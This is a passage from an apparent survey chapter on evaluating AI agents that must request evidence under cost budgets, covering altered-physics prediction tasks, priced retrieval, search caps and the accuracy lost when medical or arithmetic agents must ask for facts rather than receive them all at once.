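Jain and colleagues altered the laws so that an agent can't rely on textbook physics. Gravity may weaken in proportion to distance instead of the square of distance, or its strength may ripple as distance grows. In another version, a body becomes harder to accelerate in directions where it has recently accelerated. The fluid may experience an extra sideways force that depends on its speed or rotation. For the two quantum particles, the changes affect how the wave function determines probabilities, or how closely the particles are linked at the start.

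For each measurement $k$, the agent chooses when to measure ($t_k$), what to measure ($o_k$) and how precisely ($\sigma_k$). It might choose one of the bodies, for example, or a point in the fluid. If $s(t)$ is the state of the system at time $t$, the agent receives

$$y_k = o_k(s(t_k)) + \epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim N(0, \sigma_k^2),$$

which is the true value plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The total cost of its $K$ measurements must stay within the budget:

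$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} C(o_k, \sigma_k) \le B.$$

A reading with a typical error of 0.1 costs 2 units, one with an error of 0.01 costs 5, and one with an error of 0.001 costs 10. The budget is 200 units for the bodies and for the fluid. Measuring a quantum particle changes its state, so in that system the agent gets five trials of 30 units each, all with the same starting conditions. Within a trial, the agent can only move forward in time.

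With three bodies, a budget of 200 units buys 33 rough measurements of the whole system or 6 precise ones. A precise measurement costs five times as much as a rough one but is a hundred times as accurate. Rough measurements let the agent observe the system at many more moments.

The timing of a reading can matter as much as its precision. In a run that Jain and colleagues published, Gemini 2.5 Flash spent 30 units on precise readings of three bodies a tenth of a second after the start, to measure their accelerations. Over such a short time, a position error of 0.001 becomes an acceleration error of about 0.2, which is larger than any of the accelerations the agent expected. The agent still treated the mismatch between the measured and expected accelerations as evidence against ordinary gravity, although noise alone could explain it. Rough readings after a full second would have been about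 as informative for a fifth of the price. The agent then spent another 30 units on precise readings one second later. By then one body had almost certainly bounced off a wall, and the agent wrongly attributed its change of direction to a strong force.

After the measurements, the agent makes five predictions for times beyond the period it could observe. For the bodies, the error is

$$\text{Error} = \frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\frac{(\hat{y}_1 - y_1)^2 + \dots + (\hat{y}_N - y_N)^2}{N}},$$

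where $\hat{y}_1$ to $\hat{y}_N$ are the predicted positions, $y_1$ to $y_N$ the true ones and $L$ the length of the box's diagonal. For the fluid, Jain and colleagues use

$$\text{Error} = \sqrt{\sum_k(\hat{\omega}_k - \omega_k)^2},$$

where $\omega_k$ is the fluid's local rotation at a chosen point. The quantum error has the same form, with the probability of finding a particle in a given region in place of $\omega_k$. The three kinds of error are on different scales, so it makes no sense to compare them with one another.

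Jain and colleagues tested four Gemini models from 2025 with two sets of instructions. The base instructions explained the task and the budget. The strategy instructions also told the agent to list rival hypotheses and choose the measurement with the highest expected information gain per unit of cost. The table shows the errors under normal laws and with two alterations combined.

| Model and instructions | Bodies, normal | Bodies, altered | Fluid, normal | Fluid, altered | Quantum, normal | Quantum, altered |
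|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash Lite, base | 6.61 | 1,241.11 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 2.5 Flash Lite, strategy | 48.32 | 964.43 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 2.5 Flash, base | 5.97 | 198.69 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 Flash, strategy | 7.93 | 23.33 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| 2.5 Pro, base | 1.93 | 38.72 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 2.5 Pro, strategy | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
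| 3 Flash, base | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 3 Flash, strategy | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

More capable models generally did better. Altering the laws generally made prediction harder, though stronger alterations did not consistently make it harder than weaker ones. The strategy instructions helped Gemini 2.5 Pro in all six versions of the system of bodies, including four that the table leaves out, but Gemini 3 Flash did worse with the instructions in four of the six. Each figure comes from only three random starts, so small differences are weak evidence.

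The agents rarely worked out the altered laws. When Jain and colleagues asked for the law as a formula, the only altered law any agent got right was gravity that weakens in proportion to distance. In a separate test, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the form of the law and asked only how strongly a body's past acceleration affected it. Its estimates were consistently too low, which suggests a bias towards ordinary physics.

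An error above 1 for the bodies means that the predictions were typically off by more than the diagonal of the box, so many of them were outside it. Gemini 3 Flash's errors of 0.29 to 0.38 were lower but still poor, because an agent that always named the centre of the box would have an error of no more than about 0.29 if the bodies were spread evenly. Better measurements might not have helped much. Several bodies that attract one another and bounce off walls usually move chaotically, so tiny errors grow until long-range prediction is impossible, and the agents had to predict positions more than 300 seconds after the start. Jain and colleagues compare the models only with one another, so their results don't show how low an error is possible with a budget of 200 units.

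A simpler experiment shows how an agent might divide its money between rough and precise measurements. *CADAQUES* (Bravo-Abad, 2026) used conventional search programs, not language models, to find the temperature at which a simulated magnet changes phase. Each program had about 10 seconds of computing time. One made only precise measurements, had time for about 70 of them, and was badly wrong in four of ten runs. Another spent half its time surveying the whole range with quick, rough measurements, then made precise ones near the best result. Its largest error in ten runs was 0.098, compared with 0.130 for a program that made only rough measurements, although their typical errors were almost the same.

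### Do agents spend more when they are allowed to?

Prices can also depend on where evidence comes from. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a collection of web passages into three price tiers. Passages from open sources such as Wikipedia are free, those from ordinary websites cost 1 unit, and those from professional or restricted sources cost 4. For medical questions, the most expensive tier also includes textbooks. At each step, the agent either answers the question or picks a tier and receives the most relevant passage from it.

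The study began with simple programs that chose the passages in advance, within budgets from 0 to 30. The researchers tested five such programs on five question sets, with Qwen3-8B answering the questions. In all 25 combinations, the score fell at least once as the budget increased. The answering model could receive up to 30 passages at any budget, because free passages could fill the remaining places. A larger budget therefore mostly replaced free passages with expensive ones, which were not reliably better.

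The researchers then let two small open models buy the evidence and raised the budget from 20 to 30 units per question. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well an answer's words match the reference answer.

| Model | Questions | Spent at 20 | Spent at 30 | Score at 20 | Score at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | General | 0.50 | 1.06 | 49.9 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Medical | 5.08 | 4.72 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
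| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 13.47 | 15.54 | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical | 18.39 | 27.01 | 60.0 | 56.0 |

On medical questions, Llama spent about 90% of whatever budget it was given, but its scores did not improve. Qwen's spending hardly changed with the budget. Whether an agent spends more just because it can therefore depends on the model. Each score is based on 100 questions and has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the drops in the scores may be due to chance.

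Qwen could also plan across questions to some extent. When it had 100 units to divide among five questions, it spent less on four of the five question sets and scored as well or better on them. On the other set, it spent more and scored worse.

The prices are rough. A language model assigned a price tier to each of the 20,000 most common websites, and the researchers drew the tiers of all other sites at random. For about 27% of the web passages, the price therefore carries no information about the source, which makes it harder for any agent to learn when paying is worthwhile.

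A stronger model had the opposite problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hard questions that require searching the web. It made 13.8 searches per question when the limit was 30 and 14.2 when the limit was 100. They then added a running count of the calls used and remaining, with brief advice on how to use them. At the limit of 100, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. With the count and a limit of only 10, accuracy was 12.8%, and each question cost 6.8 cents, compared with 9.9 cents at the limit of 100 without the count. The gains were small, but accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets.

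An agent may ignore prices even when it is told what it can spend. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that models did not reliably make fewer tool calls as the cost rose, even when the prompt gave both the cost and the remaining budget. Running the same cases at several prices can reveal this problem. If an agent makes the same requests at every price, its score after costs mostly reflects how often it happens to ask.

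### Limits on searches

A cap can also show how much each additional search improves accuracy. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, gave six models the same search tool and removed it once a model had used up its allowance. The model then had to answer with what it had found. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of factual questions, averaged over the six models.

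| Question set | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 56.1 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA | 59.2 | 67.5 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.4 | 24.9 | 28.5 | 34.4 |

McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that accuracy levels off after about three searches. This clearly holds for HotpotQA, where three of the six models did slightly worse with no cap on searches than with a cap of three. On the other two sets, average accuracy rose by another 4 to 6 points when the cap was removed. Some models gained much more, such as DeepSeek V3, which improved on TriviaQA from 71.1% with three searches to 86.0% with no cap.

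The researchers also limited how many tokens a model could write. Raising this limit from 4,000 to 16,000 made a large difference on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, but generally a much smaller one on the other sets. A model that fails under a tight token limit may therefore have found the right evidence but had too few tokens to work with it.

### What to count

In hospital cases, it makes sense to count only the cost of the evidence. A scan can cost hundreds of dollars, and the tokens a model uses to decide on it usually cost far less. The difference is smaller in web search, where a search may cost a fraction of a cent and the model has to read everything it finds. Liu and colleagues therefore add the two in money:

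$$C = c_{\text{token}} + \sum_i c_i P_i,$$

where $c_{\text{token}}$ is the price of the model's tokens, $c_i$ is the number of calls to tool $i$ and $P_i$ is the price of each call. They still set the limit in calls, because calls determine how much outside information an agent can obtain, and because it is hard to know in advance how many tokens a long task will need.

A budget that counts only the price of evidence can leave out a large expense, the cost of running the model. In Gravity-Bench, the observations come from a simulation and are free, but running o4-mini on all the tasks cost $81 when it had to choose its observations, compared with $16 when it received the full table. The difference might not matter to a laboratory whose telescope time is expensive, but it would matter to a company that runs the agent thousands of times a day.

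Yue and colleagues match token use when they compare interaction with repeated independent attempts at a mathematics problem. Each model gets the number of attempts whose total token use is closest to that of one interactive run. Qwen3 Max used about 15,800 tokens per interactive run and 2,000 per attempt, so it got eight attempts. The count excludes the tokens used by the judge that checks the model's steps. This is reasonable if the judge stands in for free feedback, but it understates the cost of interaction if someone has to pay for the checking.

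Bravo-Abad's software, CADAQUES, counts both deciding and experimenting against the same budget. It tracks time, processor hours, money and tokens separately, and blocks an experiment if the estimated use would take any of them over its limit. It does not combine them into one total, because an hour on a scarce instrument has no fixed equivalent in tokens. In the magnet experiment, the most elaborate program spent 3.2% of its time deciding what to measure next, and did no better than one that chose temperatures at random. A language model might spend a much larger share of its time deciding, but Bravo-Abad did not test one.

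CADAQUES also records the estimated and actual cost of every request. In one run, the typical measurement took about 7.5 times as long as estimated, because Bravo-Abad had deliberately kept an estimate made for a different computer. An agent planning with that estimate would expect to make far more measurements than its budget allowed. When prices can vary, the designer should therefore record both figures, to avoid blaming the agent for inaccurate estimates.

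### Choosing a budget

For the car that would not start, the voltage reading with the engine running costs 15 dollars and is enough to identify the faulty alternator. With less than that, even a perfect agent would have to guess. Making each of the four possible requests once costs 61 dollars, so an agent with at least that much would not have to choose between them. The budget of 50 dollars is nearer the generous end, since it only prevents the agent from buying everything.

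In a larger test, the designer can find the lower limit for the budget by having an expert or a program solve the cases as cheaply as possible. Koblischke and colleagues wrote an expert solution for every task. For one of the altered laws of gravity, 100 evenly spaced observations gave an error of more than 1,000%, while 70 carefully planned ones gave 1.7%. The cap of 100 observations is therefore enough to solve the task, but the agent has to choose them well.

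A designer can find where a cap stops mattering by running agents with a very high one and measuring how much they use. Liu and colleagues found that only 0.8% of the questions in their main web-search test required more than 50 calls, so raising a cap from 50 to 100 would rarely make a difference. But an agent may use less than it needs. GPT-4o made only 12 observations per task in Gravity-Bench, and a cap of 12 would have hidden that it was stopping too early.

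A single budget can also favour one agent. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1 mini beat o4-mini by 85.7% to 79.3% when each could search once, but with no cap o4-mini led by 89.7% to 86.4%. The better choice may therefore depend on how much time and money the user can spend on searches. A designer should report results for at least a tight budget, one near what agents typically spend, and a generous one.

If accuracy stops rising as the budget grows, the agent may already have all the evidence it needs, or it may be failing to ask for evidence it still lacks. Giving the same agent all the evidence at the start can help show which is true.

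## Comparing an agent with itself when all the evidence is given

To find out how much accuracy an agent loses by having to ask for evidence, a designer can run the same model on the one-shot counterpart. The model's accuracy there minus its accuracy when it has to ask is its gathering loss:

$$L = A_{\text{one-shot}} - A_{\text{interactive}}.$$

### Building the counterpart

If the responder is a fixed record, a program can write the one-shot prompt by making every possible request and copying the replies into it. The model, its settings, the answer format and the grading should stay the same.

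The prompt should contain exactly the evidence that the agent could have requested. Suppose the garage's file on the car that would not start mentions a slack alternator belt, which none of the four requests would reveal. Including the note would raise the one-shot score, and the agent would get the blame for missing something it could not find. Leaving out a result that the agent could have requested would lower the one-shot score and understate how much worse the agent does when it has to ask for evidence. The designer also has to remove the diagnosis, and any reasoning that led to it, from the prompt.

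This rule is easy to break by accident. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used a test called CRAFT-MD to compare models that read a written case with models that interviewed a simulated patient. The interviewing models were told to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history. In the published example, the written case also describes what happened when a doctor pressed on the patient's blisters. A model that followed its instructions would probably never have asked about that.

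For some responders, no prompt can hold all the evidence. The SDBench gatekeeper can invent a result for any test, and a simulator can supply any number of readings. The designer then has to pick a finite set, such as the full table of star positions in Gravity-Bench, and the loss depends partly on that choice.

The counterpart can contain more evidence than the agent's budget allows, as it does for the car. The agent still doesn't have to lose, because the one reading that identifies the alternator is well within its budget.

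### Testing the difference case by case

Suppose a mechanic runs a model on 50 cars in both versions, with these invented results:

| | Right when it had to ask | Wrong when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Right with all the evidence | 26 | 10 |
| Wrong with all the evidence | 2 | 12 |

The model diagnosed 36 of the 50 cars correctly (72%) when given all the evidence and 28 (56%) when it had to ask for it, so the gathering loss is 16 points. The result was the same in both versions for 38 cars, so those cars can't show which version is harder. The whole difference comes from the other 12, of which the model got 10 right only when given all the evidence and 2 right only when it had to ask.

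McNemar's test asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each version were equally likely to win each of those 12 cars. This is the same as the chance of getting at least 10 heads or at least 10 tails in 12 tosses of a fair coin:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{12}{0} + \binom{12}{1} + \binom{12}{2}}{2^{12}} = 2 \times \frac{1 + 12 + 66}{4096} \approx 0.039.$$

If the mechanic had used 50 cars for one version and 50 different cars for the other, the same percentages would have given a p-value of about 0.10, because one group might have had easier faults. Using the same cars removes that source of error, but the test is still small, so the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 3 to 29 points.

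The two cars that the model got right only when it had to ask for evidence are worth examining. The model may have been lucky, or an irrelevant reading may have misled it when it had the full set. A single figure for the loss hides such cases because it subtracts the cases gained from the cases lost.

### A baseline with no questions

The counterpart shows how well a model does with all the evidence. In MEDIQ, a 2024 test based on medical exam questions, Li and colleagues also tested models with very little evidence. A model received the whole case, or only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, or those same details with the option of asking a simulated patient for more.

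GPT-3.5 answered 55.8% of the main set of questions correctly with the whole case, 45.6% with the opening alone, and 42.2% with the opening and the option to ask. Its gathering loss is 13.6 points. Missing evidence accounts for 10.2 of these points, and adding the option to ask accounts for the other 3.4. Across all the models, the option to ask lowered accuracy by an average of 11.3% in relative terms, and in most cases the models asked no questions.

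Li and colleagues then had the model rate its confidence on a five-point scale, with reasons, and average three such ratings before deciding whether to ask. For GPT-3.5, this closed about half of the gap between its scores with the opening alone and with the whole case. It helped Llama 3 70B much less. That model scored 60.9%, compared with 58.5% with the opening alone and 84.7% with the whole case.

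### A thousand hospital cases

*Hx2Dx* applies the paired design to 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. ("Hx" and "Dx" are doctors' shorthand for history and diagnosis.) The researchers divided each report into a script of what the patient could say, a registry of every examination and test with its result, and the final diagnosis. They left out cases in which the patient could not speak for themselves.

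The agent starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit. At each turn it asks the patient a question or requests a test, and after 50 turns it has to give a diagnosis. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite plays the patient, looks up the test results and grades the diagnosis. If the treating doctors did not do a test, Gemini reports it as unavailable and never invents a result.

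The one-shot version contains the same opening sentence, the whole script and the whole registry, including scans and other images. It leaves out the journal's discussion of the case, so the agent could, at least in principle, have requested everything in it. The same model grades both versions.

The researchers also tested how much of the loss came from the questions. GLM 5.3 Flash was the most accurate model when it had to ask, so they took its 1,000 conversations, removed its diagnoses and had the other six models finish the cases. Each model received the conversation as if it had asked the questions itself. The table shows the percentage of cases diagnosed correctly or partly correctly, where "partly" means the right kind of disease without the exact form.

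| Model | All the evidence | Had to ask | Gathering loss | GLM's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 36.5 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 25.3 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 24.8 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 36.2 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 34.2 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 44.9 |

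Every model did much worse when it had to ask, and with 1,000 paired cases none of these losses is likely to be chance. GPT-6 Luna had the highest score with all the evidence but lost the most when it had to ask, and dropped to third. It went from 4.2 points ahead of GLM to 7.0 points behind, a change that is hard to dismiss as chance. DeepSeek beat GPT-6 Luna by only 29 cases, which might be luck. If only exact diagnoses count, GLM scores 36.6%, DeepSeek 32.7% and GPT-6 Luna 27.6%, so the order stays the same and GPT-6 Luna is further behind the other two.

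Asking for longer did not separate good agents from bad ones. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but their accuracy differed by about 22 points. Most models took slightly more turns on the cases they got wrong than on those they got right. GLM, however, requested considerably more tests than any other model.

### A better interviewer's questions

With GLM's conversations, the three weakest models gained between 19.2 and 24.4 points and recovered at least about two thirds of their gathering loss. Llama 4 Scout went from 23.6% to 48.0% without any change to its medical knowledge. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4. *Hx2Dx* concludes that the weaker models mostly fail at obtaining evidence.

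That conclusion is probably right, but the conversations passed on from GLM contained more than evidence. They included its written readings of the scans and other images, which a weaker model might have misread. The questions are also clues, because a run of them about travel and insect bites suggests that a capable doctor suspects an infection, even if the patient answers no to all of them. Some of the gain may therefore come from GLM's judgement.

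The stronger models recovered much less. GPT-6 Luna gained 8.9 points, about a quarter of what it had lost, but remained 27.6 points below its one-shot score. The other models that received the conversations remained 9.9 to 22.5 points below their one-shot scores. The researchers infer that even GLM failed to obtain some of the useful evidence.

Another possibility is that the models had the evidence but used it less well because it was spread over a long conversation. In the one-shot version they read an organised script and a list of results, while in the transfer they read dozens of short exchanges in the order GLM had chosen. The experiment kept the conversational form, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from missing evidence and how much from the form.

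### School arithmetic with the facts in a database

With medical cases, it can be unclear whether a model knew enough medicine. *GSM-AGENT* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids this problem by using grade-school arithmetic problems. It splits each problem into a question and the facts needed to answer it, then turns each fact into a document such as a shopping receipt or a stock list. The agent sees only the question and must find the facts among 32,315 documents, using a search tool that returns five at a time.

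On a sample of 100 problems, OpenAI's o3 answered 68% correctly, GPT-5 67%, Claude Sonnet 4 56%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38% and DeepSeek-V3 19%. DeepSeek-V3 averaged fewer than one search per problem, while GPT-5 averaged about ten.

Zhu and colleagues say that GPT-5 lost roughly 33 points by having to search and that DeepSeek-V3 lost about 80. Both figures are 100 minus the interactive score, which assumes a perfect one-shot score. The one-shot score was close to perfect by construction, because the researchers kept a problem only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved it with all the documents in the prompt. They had good reason to filter, since turning a problem into documents can spoil it, but they applied no such check to the interactive version.

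Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems when given all the documents and 60 when it has to search, and 55 of those 60 are among the 80. Its gathering loss is 20 points. If the designer keeps only the 80, the one-shot score rises to 100% and the interactive score to 69% (55 of 80), so the loss grows to 31 points even though the model hasn't changed. Filtering with one model also increases the loss measured for other models, but by less. A filtered test is still useful for studying why agents fail on problems they ought to solve. To measure the average loss, the designer should also run both versions on the unfiltered problems, after removing any that a person finds to be broken.

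Some failures in GSM-Agent do not appear to be due to poor searching. Every model failed on the same 12% of the problems, and some of those may be ambiguous or have documents that are nearly impossible to find. However, GPT-5 found all the relevant documents in only 52% of cases. It must have answered about one problem in seven correctly without all the facts, either by guessing or because it did not need them all.

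### Returning to an earlier line of search

Zhu and colleagues looked for search patterns that the better agents shared. They sorted the documents into 250 groups by meaning and assigned each search to the nearest group. A search could open a new group, stay in the current one, or return to one the agent had left. Models that returned to earlier groups more often were more accurate. Opening new groups was only weakly related to accuracy, and models that mostly stayed in the same group tended to do worse.

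Part of this link is built into the measure. An agent can't return to a group until its third search, so a model that searches once or twice per problem will almost never return to one, however skilled it is. But accuracy barely improved when the researchers told three weaker models to continue each time they tried to stop, so more searching was not enough by itself.

They also gave four models an extra tool that worked exactly like the ordinary search but came with instructions to go back to earlier queries. The models improved in most cases. But for two of the four, telling the model to think more worked about as well as adding tools. Returning to an earlier search may help because the agent now knows what to look for, or it may just be something that careful agents do.

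### Losses from the conversation itself

CRAFT-MD contains the comparison that *Hx2Dx* lacks. After each interview, Johri and colleagues had a model rewrite the conversation as a single paragraph, using only what the patient had revealed. The model under test then diagnosed the case from that paragraph. This splits the gathering loss into two parts:

$$L = (A_{\text{one-shot}} - A_{\text{summary}}) + (A_{\text{summary}} - A_{\text{interactive}}).$$

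The first bracket is mostly the accuracy lost because evidence is missing, and the second is the accuracy lost because the evidence is presented as a conversation. The table gives accuracy in percent on 2,000 cases.

| Model and form of answer | Written case | Summary of the interview | Interview | Patient's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, four options | 82.0 | 66.9 | 62.7 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4, free answer | 48.6 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 13.3 |
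| Mistral 7B, four options | 63.7 | 51.3 | 42.6 | 44.8 |

With four options, GPT-4 lost 19.3 points, 15.1 due to missing evidence and 4.2 due to the conversation. When it had to name the disease without options, nearly all the loss came from missing evidence, and the small gain from the summary could have been chance. Mistral, a much smaller model, did slightly worse after an interview than with the opening alone, but clearly better with the summary. Its questions had therefore brought out useful information, which it failed to use until another model summarized it.

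GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern in MEDIQ. Li and colleagues removed repeated questions from its conversations and rewrote the rest as a paragraph. This raised its accuracy by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above its score with the opening alone.

*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* later applied the CRAFT-MD method to neurosurgical board questions and again found lower accuracy in conversation. In Harvard Medical School's announcement of the original study, senior author Pranav Rajpurkar attributed the drop to the need to ask the right questions, piece together scattered information and reason through symptoms, of which only the first concerns gathering evidence.

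### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model can perform much worse when it receives a task over several turns, even if asking questions hardly matters. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 600 complete instructions, which it also splits across turns, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals one more fact per turn.

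The user keeps revealing facts until the model gives a correct answer or nothing is left to reveal. The model can answer several times and needs to be right only once. Even so, all 15 models did worse on every task than when they were given everything at once, and performance fell by an average of 39%. Listing the same facts in a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so splitting them up had removed little information.

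Splitting the instructions mostly hurt reliability. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's better runs with its worse ones. The better runs scored only slightly lower after the splitting, but the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to those assumptions. Because runs vary this much, the result of a test that runs each interactive case only once will depend heavily on luck.

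Reminders helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the original instruction, 90.9% with the list, and 59.1% when the pieces arrived one by one. When the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, it scored 76.6%. Although the model then had the complete list, the earlier conversation still lowered its score by about 14 points compared with the list alone.

### Replications with newer models

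These models were from 2025 or earlier, and two groups repeated the experiment with newer models in 2026. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 of the tasks. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. It fell a further 4.4 points when the user asked two extra questions that clarified a requirement without changing it.

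The loss depended heavily on the task. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell only from 96% to 93% on code, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Five very different models all scored between 42% and 43% on the database tasks. Such close agreement suggests that something in the split version of these tasks limits every model, such as a detail that the pieces no longer make clear. Chen and colleagues did not test the pieces as a list, which would have revealed this.

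*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses, from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of about 30 points on the four kinds of task that Chen and colleagues used. The difference is partly because the lower figure includes two writing tasks, one of which, summarising documents, had the smallest loss. It is well established that a loss occurs, but its size depends on how the researchers set up the conversation.

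Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. Models received the user's messages from 48 arithmetic problems split across messages, with and without the model's replies. GPT-4o-mini solved 43 problems without its replies and 33 with them. Llama 4 Scout solved 46 without and 41 with. It solved six problems only without its replies and one only with them, a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5% level (McNemar's test, p = 0.125).

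The wider experiment by Li, Li and colleagues limits how far this explanation applies. They replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" in nearly 3,000 conversations, and scores rose by only 2.7 points on average. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involve calling software tools but fell by 13.3 points on code, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping.

Longer conversations can do more harm. Şenol also had three older models track a changing state, such as the stock in a warehouse, over 100 turns. Their accuracy dropped from about 60% to 10% within the first 20 turns. It stayed more than 50 points higher when a program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state. The program did the difficult part, which was tracking the state, so the result doesn't show that a model could have written the summary. But it shows why an agent might perform worse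 after a 50-turn interview than its evidence warrants.

According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), splitting a question over several turns changes which documents a search tool finds, even when the meaning stays the same. An agent may then lack evidence because it took the wording of its query from a fragment of the question.

None of this gives a figure for *Hx2Dx*. Laban and colleagues deliberately did not warn their models that information was missing. A diagnostic agent knows that it has to ask for more, so it should be less likely to jump to an answer. But the conversation may well account for several points of the gathering loss, and giving the agent a paragraph-length summary of each interview, as in CRAFT-MD, would be an easy way to find out.

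### Does the one-shot score overstate ability?

*Hx2Dx* calls the one-shot score an upper bound on what a model can achieve in conversation and attributes the difference to evidence gathering. This interpretation needs caution for several reasons.

The full record may include a biopsy report or genetic result that makes a hard diagnosis easy, and *Hx2Dx* acknowledges that some investigations in the record may point to the answer by themselves. The comparison is still fair in the sense that the agent could have ordered the same biopsy. But the one-shot model benefits from the treating doctors' decision to order it, which they may have made only after weeks of ruling out other causes. A score of 83.9% therefore mostly shows how well GPT-6 Luna interprets a finished investigation.

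Memory may also raise the one-shot score more than the interactive one, because a model that saw a case report in training is more likely to recognise it from the complete findings than from one sentence and a few replies. The journal published these cases over more than three decades, and *Hx2Dx* suggests comparing them by publication date to check for memorisation, but does not report such a comparison.

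The 50-turn limit and the unavailable tests both lower scores in the interactive setting. Each request for a test that nobody did uses up a turn, and the one-shot model makes no such requests. GPT-6 Luna used nearly all its turns, so its loss of 36.5 points might shrink with a higher limit. Nobody has tried this, and Gemma's results show that an agent can also waste many of its turns.

The seven models don't include the largest ones. GPT-6 Astra, which led the ranking in *TeleMedBench*, is not among them, and *Hx2Dx* calls for tests of larger reasoning models. The existing results don't show whether larger models would lose more or less. In *Hx2Dx* the model with the best one-shot score lost the most, while in GSM-Agent the stronger models of 2025 lost far less than the weaker ones. The agents in *Hx2Dx* also had no scaffold like MAI-DxO, which might have improved their questions.

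The one-shot score is also not a true upper bound, because a long record contains distractions and a good question can bring out the important point. In KlinikeBench, another medical test, some models did better in conversation than from an intake summary.

The transfer experiment is the best evidence that these objections affect the size of the loss more than its existence. GLM worked under the same 50-turn limit, with the same simulated patient and the same unavailable tests, yet each of the three weakest models gained about 20 points or more from its conversations. Neither the limit nor the missing results can explain that gain. For those models, a large part of the gathering loss comes from what they asked. The evidence is weaker for GPT-6 Luna, because most of its loss remained after the transfer.

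### Wrong levels and wrong rankings

A one-shot score can be too high and still be good enough for choosing between models. If every model lost 30 points by having to ask for evidence, the ranking would stay the same. Two models change places only when their losses differ by more than their one-shot scores do. GPT-6 Luna led GLM by 4.2 points on the one-shot test but lost 11.2 points more than GLM by having to ask, so it ended up with the lower score.

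In *Hx2Dx*, the seven models ranked in mostly the same order on the one-shot and interview versions. The order changed in only four of the 21 pairs of models. Two of those pairs include GPT-6 Luna, and the other two match Gemma with models that scored within 3 points of it on the one-shot version. The same four models were the top four in both versions. A hospital that relied on the one-shot scores would have avoided the three weak models, but it would have picked the third-best interviewer and expected it to be right 84% of the time, when it was actually right 47% of the time in interviews.

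Li, Li and colleagues conclude from their experiment that a strong one-shot score does not imply robustness in conversation. Grok 4.5 had the highest one-shot score, but GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest loss in conversation. A model can lose more than its rivals and still have the highest score in conversation, so a difference in losses doesn't by itself mean that the model with the best one-shot score was the wrong choice.

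One-shot scores can also fail to rank models. School arithmetic is so easy for current models that they would all score near the top with all the facts in the prompt. The models in GSM-Agent scored between 13% and 68% when they had to find the facts themselves. A one-shot test would not show this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants an agent to search company files.

### Where a one-shot test is enough

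Some models will receive all their evidence at once when people use them. A system that gives a second opinion on a completed hospital file, or answers questions about a lawyer's uploaded contract, doesn't choose what to look at. A one-shot test on similar files measures that job directly, and an interactive test would add noise from a simulated patient or customer for no benefit. According to *Hx2Dx*, the danger lies in uses such as symptom checkers and triage, where the model talks to the patient before a clinician does and its questions determine what evidence anyone will have.

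One-shot tests are also better for checking whether a model has the necessary knowledge. They need one call per case, while an interview may need 50, and their results vary less from run to run. A developer checking whether new training data improved a model's knowledge of rare diseases would learn more from 1,000 written cases than from a few dozen interviews. If the model fails when given the whole record, asking better questions is unlikely to help.

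## Scoring the requests as well as the answer

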